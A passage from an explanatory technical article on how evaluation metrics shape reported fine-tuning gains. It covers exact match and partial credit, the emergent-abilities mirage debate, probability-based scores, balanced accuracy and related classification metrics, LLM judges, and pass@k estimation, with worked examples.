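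On the four such questions in the 2026 biology paper, that model and a fixed string of answers, chosen without reading the questions, each got 11 of 16 statements right. The model got three, two, three and three statements right, which earned 1.75 points with no question fully correct. The fixed string got two, four, one and four right, which earned 2.35 points with two questions fully correct. Across all the papers, Claude Sonnet 5 judged slightly more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B (93.5% against 92.6%) but earned slightly fewer points per question (0.881 against 0.884). A model before and after fine-tuning could differ in the same way, although neither comparison here tests that.

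In a calculation, an early error can also cause later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models make more mistakes when the context includes their earlier mistakes. It also reports that larger models are no less prone to this, but that reasoning at length before answering reduces it. *LEAD* (2026) finds that accuracy falls rapidly on long tasks made up of simple steps.

A single uncorrected mistake makes an exact match impossible, so any further mistakes it causes lower only the partial credit. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to continue correctly after a mistake would raise its partial credit but leave its exact-match score unchanged, unless the model also learned to go back and correct the mistake.

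### Token edit distance and emergent abilities

Researchers worked out much of this while debating model size rather than fine-tuning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then improved sharply.

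In one of their cases, fine-tuning a model to write out its intermediate steps improved eight-digit addition only if the model had at least 40 million parameters. All-or-nothing scoring could produce such a threshold by itself. If training raised a small model's accuracy per digit from 30% to 50%, the model would still get only 0.4% of eight-digit answers fully right.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that exact match might make gradual improvement look like emergence. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, derived the *p*ᴸ formula and tested its predictions on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They scored the same outputs by accuracy and by token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn the model's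 answer into the correct one. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size, while edit distance improved smoothly.

If errors are independent and the model writes the right number of tokens, the expected edit distance is *L*(1 − *p*). Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.90 halves this distance at every length, from 1 to 0.5 wrong tokens in five-token answers and from 4 to 2 in twenty-token answers. This is why edit distance doesn't show the peak in the table above.

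Two further results support their explanation. With a larger test set, even the smallest GPT-3 models got more sums exactly right than chance would predict, so some of the earlier zeros were due to testing on too few questions. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump using small networks trained to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size, but when they gave credit only for labelling all three images in a set correctly, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability abruptly.

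*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), cites accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. Accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling of size over the first interval and 19 over the second. If the answers had three digits with independent errors, the formula would give accuracies per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%, which are gains of about 19 points per doubling and then 13. The jump is thus compatible with steady progress on single digits, but the calculation doesn't prove such progress because it assumes the formula holds.

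### Objections to the mirage argument

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities of language models appear to come from the choice of metric. They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, but even their narrower claim has met several objections.

Before Schaeffer and colleagues published their paper, Wei and colleagues had rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlapping text, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, are themselves sharp. BLEU, for example, multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence scores zero however many single words match. This is a good reply for those two metrics, but it doesn't cover BLEURT, a trained scoring model under which the jumps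 also remained.

Berti and colleagues question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. If the correct answer is 9724 and the model answers 2724, only one token is wrong (assuming one token per digit), but the answer is off by 7,000. Conversely, if the correct answer is 10000, 9999 is off by only one, yet no digit matches. Edit distance measures the similarity between strings, so a smooth curve shows that the digits were becoming more similar to the correct answer, but not necessarily that the model was learning to add. Schaeffer and colleagues' main point still holds, since the curves show that the outputs of models with near-zero accuracy were changing in an orderly way.

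Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic scale on the graph of accuracy for the larger test set, because it makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look like one more even step. They consider that rise a jump in its own right, as would anyone who needs correct sums.

Edit distance may also poorly predict whether exact answers will follow. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that it correlated poorly with exact match on a task that asks models to unscramble words. Edit distance improved with model size and then levelled off, and it hardly distinguished easy words from hard ones. Wu and Lo didn't test this correlation on arithmetic, where a correct digit may be better evidence of progress than a correct letter is in unscrambling.

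More recent experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on simple tasks such as counting, changing only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appeared, most runs either clearly failed or clearly succeeded, but the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. In a related experiment on language models, runs still formed two clusters when scored with a continuous metric. A single fine-tuning run could likewise fall in either cluster, and its gain would then be weak evidence about the training method. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

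### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Partial credit still depends on the answer the model writes. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead measure the probability it assigned to the correct answer, which shows changes too small to alter any written answer.

One such measure is log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole correct answer. The logarithm of *p*ᴸ is *L* × ln *p*, so in the twenty-step case, raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the log-probability from −4.46 to −2.11. If training raised the probability of the whole correct answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, a hundred sampled answers would probably all still be wrong, but the log-probability would rise by 6.9.

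In Wei and colleagues' analysis of six emergent tasks, the log-probability of the correct answer rose with model size even while accuracy was no better than chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options at first rose together, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at the model size where accuracy rose.

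The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions, has the same weakness. It is the squared difference between the model's probability for each option and the correct value (1 if the option is right, 0 if it is wrong), summed over the options and averaged over the questions. Lower is better. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump in accuracy, they found that the Brier score improved smoothly.

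An invented example shows a possible cause of a smooth improvement. A test has four options per question, and each letter is correct equally often. At first the model assigns a probability of 70% to option A and 10% to each of the others on every question. After some training it assigns 25% to every option. After more training it assigns 40% to the correct option and 20% to each of the others.

| Measure | Always favours A | Spreads evenly | Favours the correct option |
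|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Average probability of the correct option | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Average log-probability of the correct option | −1.82 | −1.39 | −0.92 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 1.02 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The model only stops favouring A in the first stage of training, and it learns nothing about the questions until the second. Yet the Brier score improves by 0.27 in each stage, and the log-probability also improves by similar amounts in both. The average probability of the correct option stays at 25% until the model can tell right options from wrong ones. Accuracy has a different fault, since it jumps to 100% while the model is still far from certain.

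Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters from scratch and tested them at intervals on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese examination questions. Accuracy stayed near 25% until the models' average error in predicting text fell below a threshold that was the same for all three sizes. The average probability of the correct option also began to rise at that threshold. The Brier score began improving earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score for spreading probability evenly over four options.

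Their evidence is more relevant to gains from training than a comparison of model sizes, because they tracked the same models during training. But those models were being pretrained on trillions of tokens, while fine-tuning is much shorter and usually starts from a model that is already well above chance. For such a model, the practical lesson is to report the Brier score for even guessing beside the scores before and after fine-tuning, so that readers don't mistake an improvement from 1.02 to 0.75 for a gain in knowledge.

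Wu and Lo propose a variant that uses only the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. For each of 56 models, they averaged the squared difference between this share and 1. By this measure, performance still jumped on MMLU and on an arithmetic test, but it rose smoothly on questions in Persian. In the invented example, their variant also improves in the first stage, but only by 0.07, compared with 0.20 in the second.

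They also found that a flat average can hide opposite trends. Among models too small to show the jump, performance on the hardest questions first fell and then rose with size, while performance on the easiest did the reverse. If fine-tuning had similar effects, an average gain of zero could combine improvement on some questions with losses on others.

### The logit of the pass rate

Many testers can't see a model's probabilities, especially when they use a commercial model. They can still convert the pass rate *r*, the share of items the model passes, to its logit, ln(*r* ÷ (1 − *r*)). A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the logit, compared with 0.04 for a rise from 50% to 51%, so gains near zero become much more visible.

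The logit is calculated from the pass rate alone, so unlike log-probability and partial credit, it cannot show progress in answers that still fail. It also does not remove the effect of length. When per-step accuracy *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the logit of the exact-match score rises by 0.81 on one-step problems and by 2.47 on twenty-step problems. The logit of a zero pass rate is negative infinity, so testers first add a small number of imaginary passes and failures. With one of each added, a model that passes none of 20 items gets −3.0 and a model that passes none of 200 gets −5.3, so a gain measured from zero depends partly on the size of the test.

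Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea in *ProactBench*, which tests whether an assistant acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated. In the hardest part, where the user has already signalled that the task is finished, 16 models had pass rates from 1.0% to 37.2%. The smaller models were near zero, which looked like an emergent ability. Citing Schaeffer and colleagues, the researchers therefore computed a smoothed logit for each model with each of 24 styles of user, then fitted a line for each model relating its logits to the difficulty of the styles. The lines were roughly parallel, which suggests that a difficult user lowers most models' logits by similar amounts.

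That is a sensible check on whether the raw percentages exaggerate differences between models. It is weaker evidence about emergence, because the lines relate scores to user style, not to model size or training. This part of the benchmark also has 191 items, or about eight per style. When a model passes none of the eight, its logit depends as much on the smoothing rule as on the model's performance.

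### Progress and usable answers

Harfi and colleagues report the pass rate alongside a score that gives half credit for a partly successful response. A gain in partial credit after fine-tuning supports the claim that the model's answers have moved closer to the answer key, but it doesn't show that more of them are usable. In the twenty-step example, training halves the number of wrong steps, yet 88% of the answers still contain a mistake. A teacher may still find these answers useful, but a program that transfers money can't use an amount with one wrong digit.

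A gain in partial credit may not show progress on the full task, because some parts of an answer are easier than others. For example, the product of 47 and 86 is 4042. A model could get the final 2 by multiplying 7 by 6, and the first 4 by rounding to 50 times 90. If fine-tuning taught only those shortcuts, the model could get half the per-digit credit without being able to multiply two-digit numbers. Scoring each digit position separately would reveal this, because only the first and last digits would improve.

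A gain in exact match shows that more answers are fully correct, but its size is a poor guide to how much the model has learned. The same halving of errors per step can add 27 points on six-step problems but only half a point on fifty-step problems. A tester who saw only the smaller gain might abandon a method that was working.

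## Balanced accuracy and gains on classification tasks

In a classification task, the answer is one label from a short list, so a model can't earn partial credit for correct digits or steps. However, the mix of labels in the test affects accuracy, since a model can score higher just by giving the more common label more often. Fine-tuning on examples with a similar mix can teach it to do this.

### The confusion table

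With two labels, "yes" and "no", a confusion table sorts the answers into four groups.

| Key | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN) |
| no | false positives (FP) | true negatives (TN) |

If the abbreviations stand for the number of answers in each group, then:

- true positive rate (TPR) = TP ÷ (TP + FN)
- true negative rate (TNR) = TN ÷ (TN + FP)
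- accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2

The two rates are the shares of "yes" items and "no" items that the model labels correctly, also called the recall of each class. Accuracy averages these rates too, but weights each by the size of its class, so it equals balanced accuracy when the classes are the same size.

Suppose a test has 900 items whose correct answer is "no" and 100 whose correct answer is "yes". The base model gets 60% of each class right. Fine-tuned model A always answers "no", and fine-tuned model B gets 80% of each class right.

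| Model | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 | 40 | 540 | 360 | 60% | 60% |
| Tuned A | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 | 90% | 50% |
| Tuned B | 80 | 20 | 720 | 180 | 80% | 80% |

A gains 30 points in accuracy but loses 10 in balanced accuracy, while B gains 20 points in both. Ranking them by gain therefore puts A first under accuracy and B first under balanced accuracy.

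Fine-tuning can produce a model that gives every input the majority label. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) reports that a DeBERTa-v3 model fine-tuned on a very small, unbalanced dataset did this for every test item, with high confidence.

Balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of Youden's *J*, a statistic from medical testing:

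*J* = TPR + TNR − 1, so balanced accuracy = (*J* + 1) ÷ 2.

A model that ignores the items and answers "yes" with probability *q* has a TPR of *q* and a TNR of 1 − *q*. Its *J* is therefore 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50% for any *q*. A perfect classifier has a *J* of 1. A negative *J* means that swapping the model's two labels would make it better than chance.

With *K* classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the *K* recalls, and a constant answer scores 1/*K*. *J* can be extended to several classes by comparing each class with all the others and averaging the results. If every class has equal weight in these comparisons, the average *J* is (*K* × balanced accuracy − 1) ÷ (*K* − 1). A balanced accuracy of 50% therefore corresponds to a *J* of 0 (chance level) with two classes and 0.46 with thirteen.

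### Discrimination and label preference

A model's answers depend both on how well it can tell the classes apart and on how readily it gives each label. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human judgments, separates the two. It treats the judge as weighing the evidence for "yes" as a single number and answering "yes" when that number exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models with these formulas, where FPR is the false positive rate, 1 − TNR:

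- sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(TPR) − *z*(FPR)
- criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(TPR) + *z*(FPR)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for "yes" items and the average for "no" items. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between these averages. The formulas assume that the evidence in both classes follows bell curves of equal width.

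On this account, the base model above has a sensitivity of 0.51 and model B has 1.68, both with a criterion of 0. Raising B's threshold to a criterion of 1.31 would lower its TPR from 80% to 32% and raise its TNR from 80% to 98%. Accuracy would rise from 80% to 91.8% while balanced accuracy would fall from 80% to 65.3%, although the model would still rank the items in the same order.

Calibration can cause such a shift. A model's label probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the items to which it gives a 30% probability of "yes" are "yes". A criterion of 0 suits a test in which both labels are equally common. When only one item in ten is "yes", a calibrated model answers "yes" only if its evidence favours "yes" by more than 9 to 1. For B, this means a criterion of 1.31, which also maximises its accuracy. The base model's evidence is so weak that only about 2 in 100,000 "yes"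 items would exceed the 9-to-1 threshold, so calibrating it turns it into model A. A model can therefore gain 30 points in accuracy by learning only that "no" is common.

The default threshold can also hide good discrimination. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) tests MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine, on chest X-rays. It measures discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random "yes" item gets a higher score than a random "no" item. For the label "No Finding", the AUC was 0.921, but at the usual 50% threshold the model called effectively every X-ray abnormal, which would give a balanced accuracy of about 50%. A better threshold, chosen on separate labelled data, could raise that score without any training. MedGemma also discriminated better than the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B, with an average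 AUC over all the labels of 0.819 compared with 0.535.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, finds that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, can change both a model's sensitivity and its criterion. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. When the prompt stated how common AI texts were, the base models adjusted their answers too little, and most of the post-trained models adjusted them too much. Post-training also lowered sensitivity by an average of 0.34. A stronger preference for answering "human" would change only the criterion, so it cannot explain this drop.

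*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compared fine-tuning with calibration, which adjusts a model's output probabilities. The comparison covered 13 test configurations where Jev, a classifier that works from a prompt, did worse than published methods. Calibrating Jev with 400 labelled examples closed a median of 23% of the gap. A Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, closed 97%. Calibration alone therefore left most of the gap, but fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference because the two results come from different models.

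Recent models still favor some labels over others. In Tran and Saparov's *GraphNIAH* (2026), models read descriptions of scientific papers and judge whether a chain of citations connects two of them. On the longest chains, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than random guessing, mostly because they answered "no". Training them to answer "yes" more often would not raise their balanced accuracy unless they also learned which papers were connected.

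Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which label a model prefers. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 999 claims before fine-tuning them. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B had similar balanced accuracies, 55.9% and 54.1%, but their true negative rates were 19.1% and 79.5%, which implies true positive rates of about 93% and 29%. Reporting both rates before and after fine-tuning would show changes in preference that can't be seen in the average.

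### Other metrics on the same example

Several other metrics are common in papers on classification. The table shows their values on the invented test, and its last column is for model B at the higher threshold.

| Metric | Base | Tuned A | Tuned B | B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 91.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| AUC | 0.64 | unknown | 0.88 | 0.88 |
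| F1 for "yes" | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

AUC is the only one of these metrics that does not depend on the threshold, but it requires a score for each item, not just an answer. The AUC values in the table assume bell-shaped score distributions. Model A's AUC cannot be determined from its answers alone, because it would still be 0.64 if A is the base model with a very high threshold, but 0.50 if A gives every item the same score.

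F1 for "yes" is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out the true negatives. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the model's labels and the key:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

For model A this is zero divided by zero, which testers conventionally count as zero. Cohen's kappa is (accuracy − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*), where *e* is the expected accuracy if the model's labels were shuffled at random among the examples.

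B scores higher than the base model on all of these metrics, while A does not improve on any of them. Changing the threshold lowers balanced accuracy by almost 15 points but slightly raises macro-F1, the Matthews correlation and kappa.

F1, the Matthews correlation and kappa also depend on the mix of classes. On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" items, model B's F1 would be 0.80 instead of 0.44, and its Matthews correlation and kappa would both be 0.60. In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of offensive language in Danish, the best fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.84 on balanced data and a lower score on data with unequal classes. Another fine-tuned model, ScandiBERT, got its score on the balanced data by labelling every text offensive, which gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the texts are offensive.

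Macro-F1 can also obscure whether a model predicts too many positives or too few. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), one trained model had a macro-F1 of 41.2% even though it labelled every call negative for high risk and so would miss every caller in danger. On a different risk label, three others scored between 33.6% and 37.2%. They labelled almost every call positive, so they would send nearly every caller for urgent attention.

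### Reported gains under both metrics

Du, He and colleagues (2026) show in *MSIU-Bench* how far apart the two gains can be. They used LoRA to fine-tune models on questions about conversations in videos, such as who is speaking to whom. They scored each of the 12 main tasks separately and then averaged the scores. The table shows the results in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in accuracy | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain in macro-F1 |
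|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 24.4 | 55.1 | 30.8 | 2.6 | 10.7 |
| D-ORCA-8B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 28.4 | 59.2 | 30.8 | 19.9 | 26.3 |

The Qwen and Gemma models gained almost the same amount in accuracy, but Gemma's gain in balanced accuracy was more than seven times as large. Qwen's gain in accuracy must have come disproportionately from the common classes, though the model may still have become much better at telling the classes apart. In the invented example, moving from the base model to model B at the higher threshold adds 31.8 points of accuracy and only 5.3 points of balanced accuracy, although the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.88. Reporting an AUC for each class before and after fine-tuning would help to distinguish a model that has become better at telling classes apart from one that predicts common labels more often.

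The choice of metric also affects how close a small tuned model appears to a much stronger one. The tuned D-ORCA was 3.4 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon in accuracy on these tasks but 16.6 points behind in balanced accuracy. On nine yes/no tasks, it was 2.5 points ahead in accuracy but 2.3 points behind in balanced accuracy.

More often, papers report accuracy alongside macro-F1. Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination*, asked models to rate reports of cyber attacks as high, medium or low threats. Always answering "low" gives an accuracy of 68.3% and a macro-F1 of 0.271. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 70.4% and its macro-F1 from 0.267 to 0.574. Most of the 43.9-point gain in accuracy only brought the model level with always answering "low", which it beat by 2.1 points. But its macro-F1 was more than twice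 as high, so it had learned more than a preference for "low". After fine-tuning, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had an accuracy of 67.5%, slightly below that of always answering "low", but a macro-F1 of 0.520.

Those models were trained on equal numbers of high, medium and low threats. When Wang, Kurfalı and Iacovazzi used all the training data, in which 68% of the reports were low threats, the tuned models answered "low" in over 90% of test cases. Their accuracy was high, but their macro-F1 was poor. The mix of labels in the training data can thus determine whether a model is closer to A or to B.

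Balancing the training data does not always remove a model's preference for certain labels. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on balanced data and tested it on 495 videos, 45 for each of 11 emotions. Before fine-tuning, the model answered "neutral" 190 times. Afterwards, its most frequent answer appeared 117 times, and its macro-F1 had risen from 0.245 to 0.315. But it now overused "helplessness", and only 20% of those answers were correct.

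Even when a paper reports only accuracy, it is useful to compare the result with the score of a constant answer. In *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (2026), a fine-tuned model classified the sentiment of comments on health and fitness videos with 78.0% accuracy, up from 54.3% for a general model. Labeling every comment positive would have scored 71%, so the first 16.7 points of the 23.7-point gain only brought accuracy up to that level.

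Optimising a prompt for accuracy can have the same effect as fine-tuning. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) used an automatic search to find better prompts for Qwen3-14B on a test about ageing. Two of the prompts raised accuracy from 20.3% to 54.0% and 54.5%, but the best constant answer scored 53.9%. On the mortality part of the test, the share of the model's readable answers that were "yes" rose from 16% to 95% and 98%. In a later study, they optimised prompts for balanced accuracy instead. In all four comparisons, recall was higher for the rarer class and lower for the more common one, but the differences in balanced accuracy were too uncertain to show an overall benefit.

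### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

When there is no answer key, testers often use a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether each output is acceptable. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that testers should choose between judges by balanced accuracy. Their argument also applies to gains from fine-tuning. If a share *x* of a model's outputs truly has some property, such as breaking a safety rule, the judge will report a share

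*y* = TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*).

If the true share changes by Δ*x*, the reported share changes by

Δ*y* = (TPR − FPR) × Δ*x* = *J* × Δ*x*.

The judge therefore multiplies every true difference by *J*. For example, a judge with 80% balanced accuracy has a *J* of 0.6, so a true gain of 20 points appears as 12 points.

Collot and colleagues give the example of two judges tested on 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% of which were violations. The lenient judge caught 57% of the violations and correctly passed 92% of the other outputs. The strict judge caught 76% and correctly passed 85%. The lenient judge scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%), F1 and macro-F1, but the strict judge scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

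The strict judge preserves more of each difference, with a *J* of 0.61 against 0.49 for the lenient judge. But it raises more false alarms, which makes its verdicts more variable. Dividing each *J* by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for the strict judge and 1.53 for the lenient one, so the two would detect a small difference between models about equally well with the same number of outputs. The Matthews correlation, which accounts for this variability, is also almost the same for both (0.43 and 0.42). Balanced accuracy therefore indicates how much a judge shrinks a gain, but not always how easily the judge detects it.

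To compare the metrics more widely, Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases, each with three judges and five models. In each case, they selected the judge that scored best by each metric on a labelled set, then checked whether that judge ranked the models most accurately. Balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Selecting by balanced accuracy also lost less ranking accuracy on average, 3.3 points compared with 6.7 when selecting by accuracy.

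These success rates are not reliable estimates for real judges. The simulation drew each judge's true and false positive rates independently between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than a coin toss. Few testers would consider such judges, and real candidates are probably more similar to each other.

The formula for Δ*y* also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail, since some judges favour outputs from related models. Fine-tuning could cause a similar problem by changing output style. If a judge is more likely to mark confident-sounding answers as correct, training that makes a model sound more confident will raise the reported score even if the answers are no better. High balanced accuracy on the base model's outputs does not rule this out, so the labelled set should also include outputs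 from the tuned model.

### Token accuracy in OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Some training software reports an "accuracy" that is not the share of correct labels. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI's fine-tuning service reported the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly, given the correct tokens before them. Experiments with one-token answers indicated that the count included two further tokens that the user never sees, probably an end marker and another special token. The model almost always predicts these two correctly, so

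reported accuracy = (2 + share of labels correct) ÷ 3.

Random guessing between two equally common labels therefore scores 83.3%, and a model that gets every label wrong scores 66.7%. An improvement in accuracy from 50% to 90% appears as a rise from 83.3% to 96.7%, one third of its true size. A model that always gives the majority label on data with a 90:10 split also scores 96.7%.

The experiments trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 conversations at a time, with two to six colour names as possible answers. The reported figures matched the formula. The experiments did not cover longer answers, in which the two hidden tokens would count for less. Scoring the labels separately on a test set avoids the problem.

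### Class frequencies, costs and unreadable answers

One weakness of balanced accuracy is that it ignores how common each class is in real use. Model B has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but if only 10% of real cases are "yes", it will give 180 false alarms for every 80 correct warnings, so fewer than a third of its warnings will be right.

Balanced accuracy also gives the two kinds of error different weights. On the invented test, each missed "yes" item lowers it by half a point, nine times as much as a false alarm, while plain accuracy weights the two errors equally. Neither weighting necessarily matches the harm the errors do in practice. Model B misses 80 fewer "yes" items than model A but raises 180 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is likely for a cancer screening test but may not be for a filter that deletes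 email. When the harm from each kind of error is known, the total harm is a better metric than either form of accuracy.

Giving rare classes equal weight also makes the score depend heavily on a few items. On one task in *MSIU-Bench*, which asks whether the speaker is the person wearing the camera, someone else or nobody, the wearer was speaking in only 18 test items. Du, He and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon got 16 of these right, while video-SALMONN 2 Pro 32B got one right but had higher overall accuracy (79.2% against 71.7%). Balanced accuracy is more informative here, but each of those 18 answers changes it by 1.9 points, so small gains may be noise.

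Balanced accuracy needs a rule for answers that an extractor can't read. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs in each class are unreadable, and it labels 80% of the rest correctly. Balanced accuracy is 56% if unreadable outputs count as wrong, 80% if they are left out, and 71% if they are treated as coin tosses. If fine-tuning makes every output readable but the model still labels 80% correctly, the gain is 24, 0 or 9 points respectively. Du, He and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong, as Inspect does. Under that rule, a score below 50% no longer implies that swapping the labels would help. Readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose if the confusion table includes a column for unreadable answers.

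Plain accuracy is the right choice when the test has the same mix of classes as real use, all errors are about equally serious, and the goal is to estimate how many answers will be correct. It also suits open-ended arithmetic, where there is no short list of labels to average over. On an unbalanced test, it should appear beside the score from always giving the most common answer.

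## Pass@k and what extra attempts do to a gain

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For that problem, therefore,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The score on a test is the average of this value over the problems, so it depends on how a model's successes are spread across the problems as well as on how many there are. A model with a pass@1 of 40% has a pass@4 of 87% if it solves each problem on 40% of attempts, but a pass@4 of only 40% if it always solves 40% of the problems and never solves the rest. An inequality in *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1* by Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) shows that these are the highest and lowest possible pass@4 scores for that pass@1.

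### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Testers don't know *p*, so they draw *n* samples per problem and count the correct ones, *c*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*).

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. For example, if 2 of 10 samples are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

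Substituting *c*/*n* for *p* in the first formula gives 0.67 instead. If *p* is 0.2, this happens to be exactly right, which makes the estimator look worse than the naive formula. But *c* varies from one set of ten samples to the next. Averaged over all the values *c* can take when *p* is 0.2, the naive formula gives 0.59, while the estimator gives the true value of 0.67. The naive formula is too low on average because pass@k rises steeply at small *p* and then flattens, so sets with too few successes lower the result more than sets with too many raise it.

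Chen and colleagues drew *n* = 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@*k* for *k* up to 100. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian replacement for pass@*k*, warns that the results become unstable when *k* is close to *n*.

The samples must also be separate attempts. If a tester counts unit tests, the small checks that a program has to pass, as attempts, a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *Beyond Pass@k* and call the mistake current practice, but they demonstrate it only with simulated agents in their own benchmark.

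### Pass@1 and greedy accuracy

At *k* = 1 the estimator reduces to *c*/*n*, the share of sampled answers that are correct. Greedy accuracy instead depends only on the one answer that greedy decoding produces. Some papers do not clearly distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues computed pass@1 for one set of fine-tuned models at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding. *AGPO* (2026) treats pass@1 as an approximation of greedy accuracy, but the earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill show that this approximation can be poor.

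The best temperature also depends on *k*. Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on Python code, scored best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right. If a tester uses the same temperature for every *k*, part of the gain may reflect whether that temperature suits the base model or the fine-tuned model better.

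### Why the gain changes with *k*

Suppose a base model solves each problem with probability 0.2. After fine-tuning, it solves half of the problems with probability 0.8 each and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | +20.0 |
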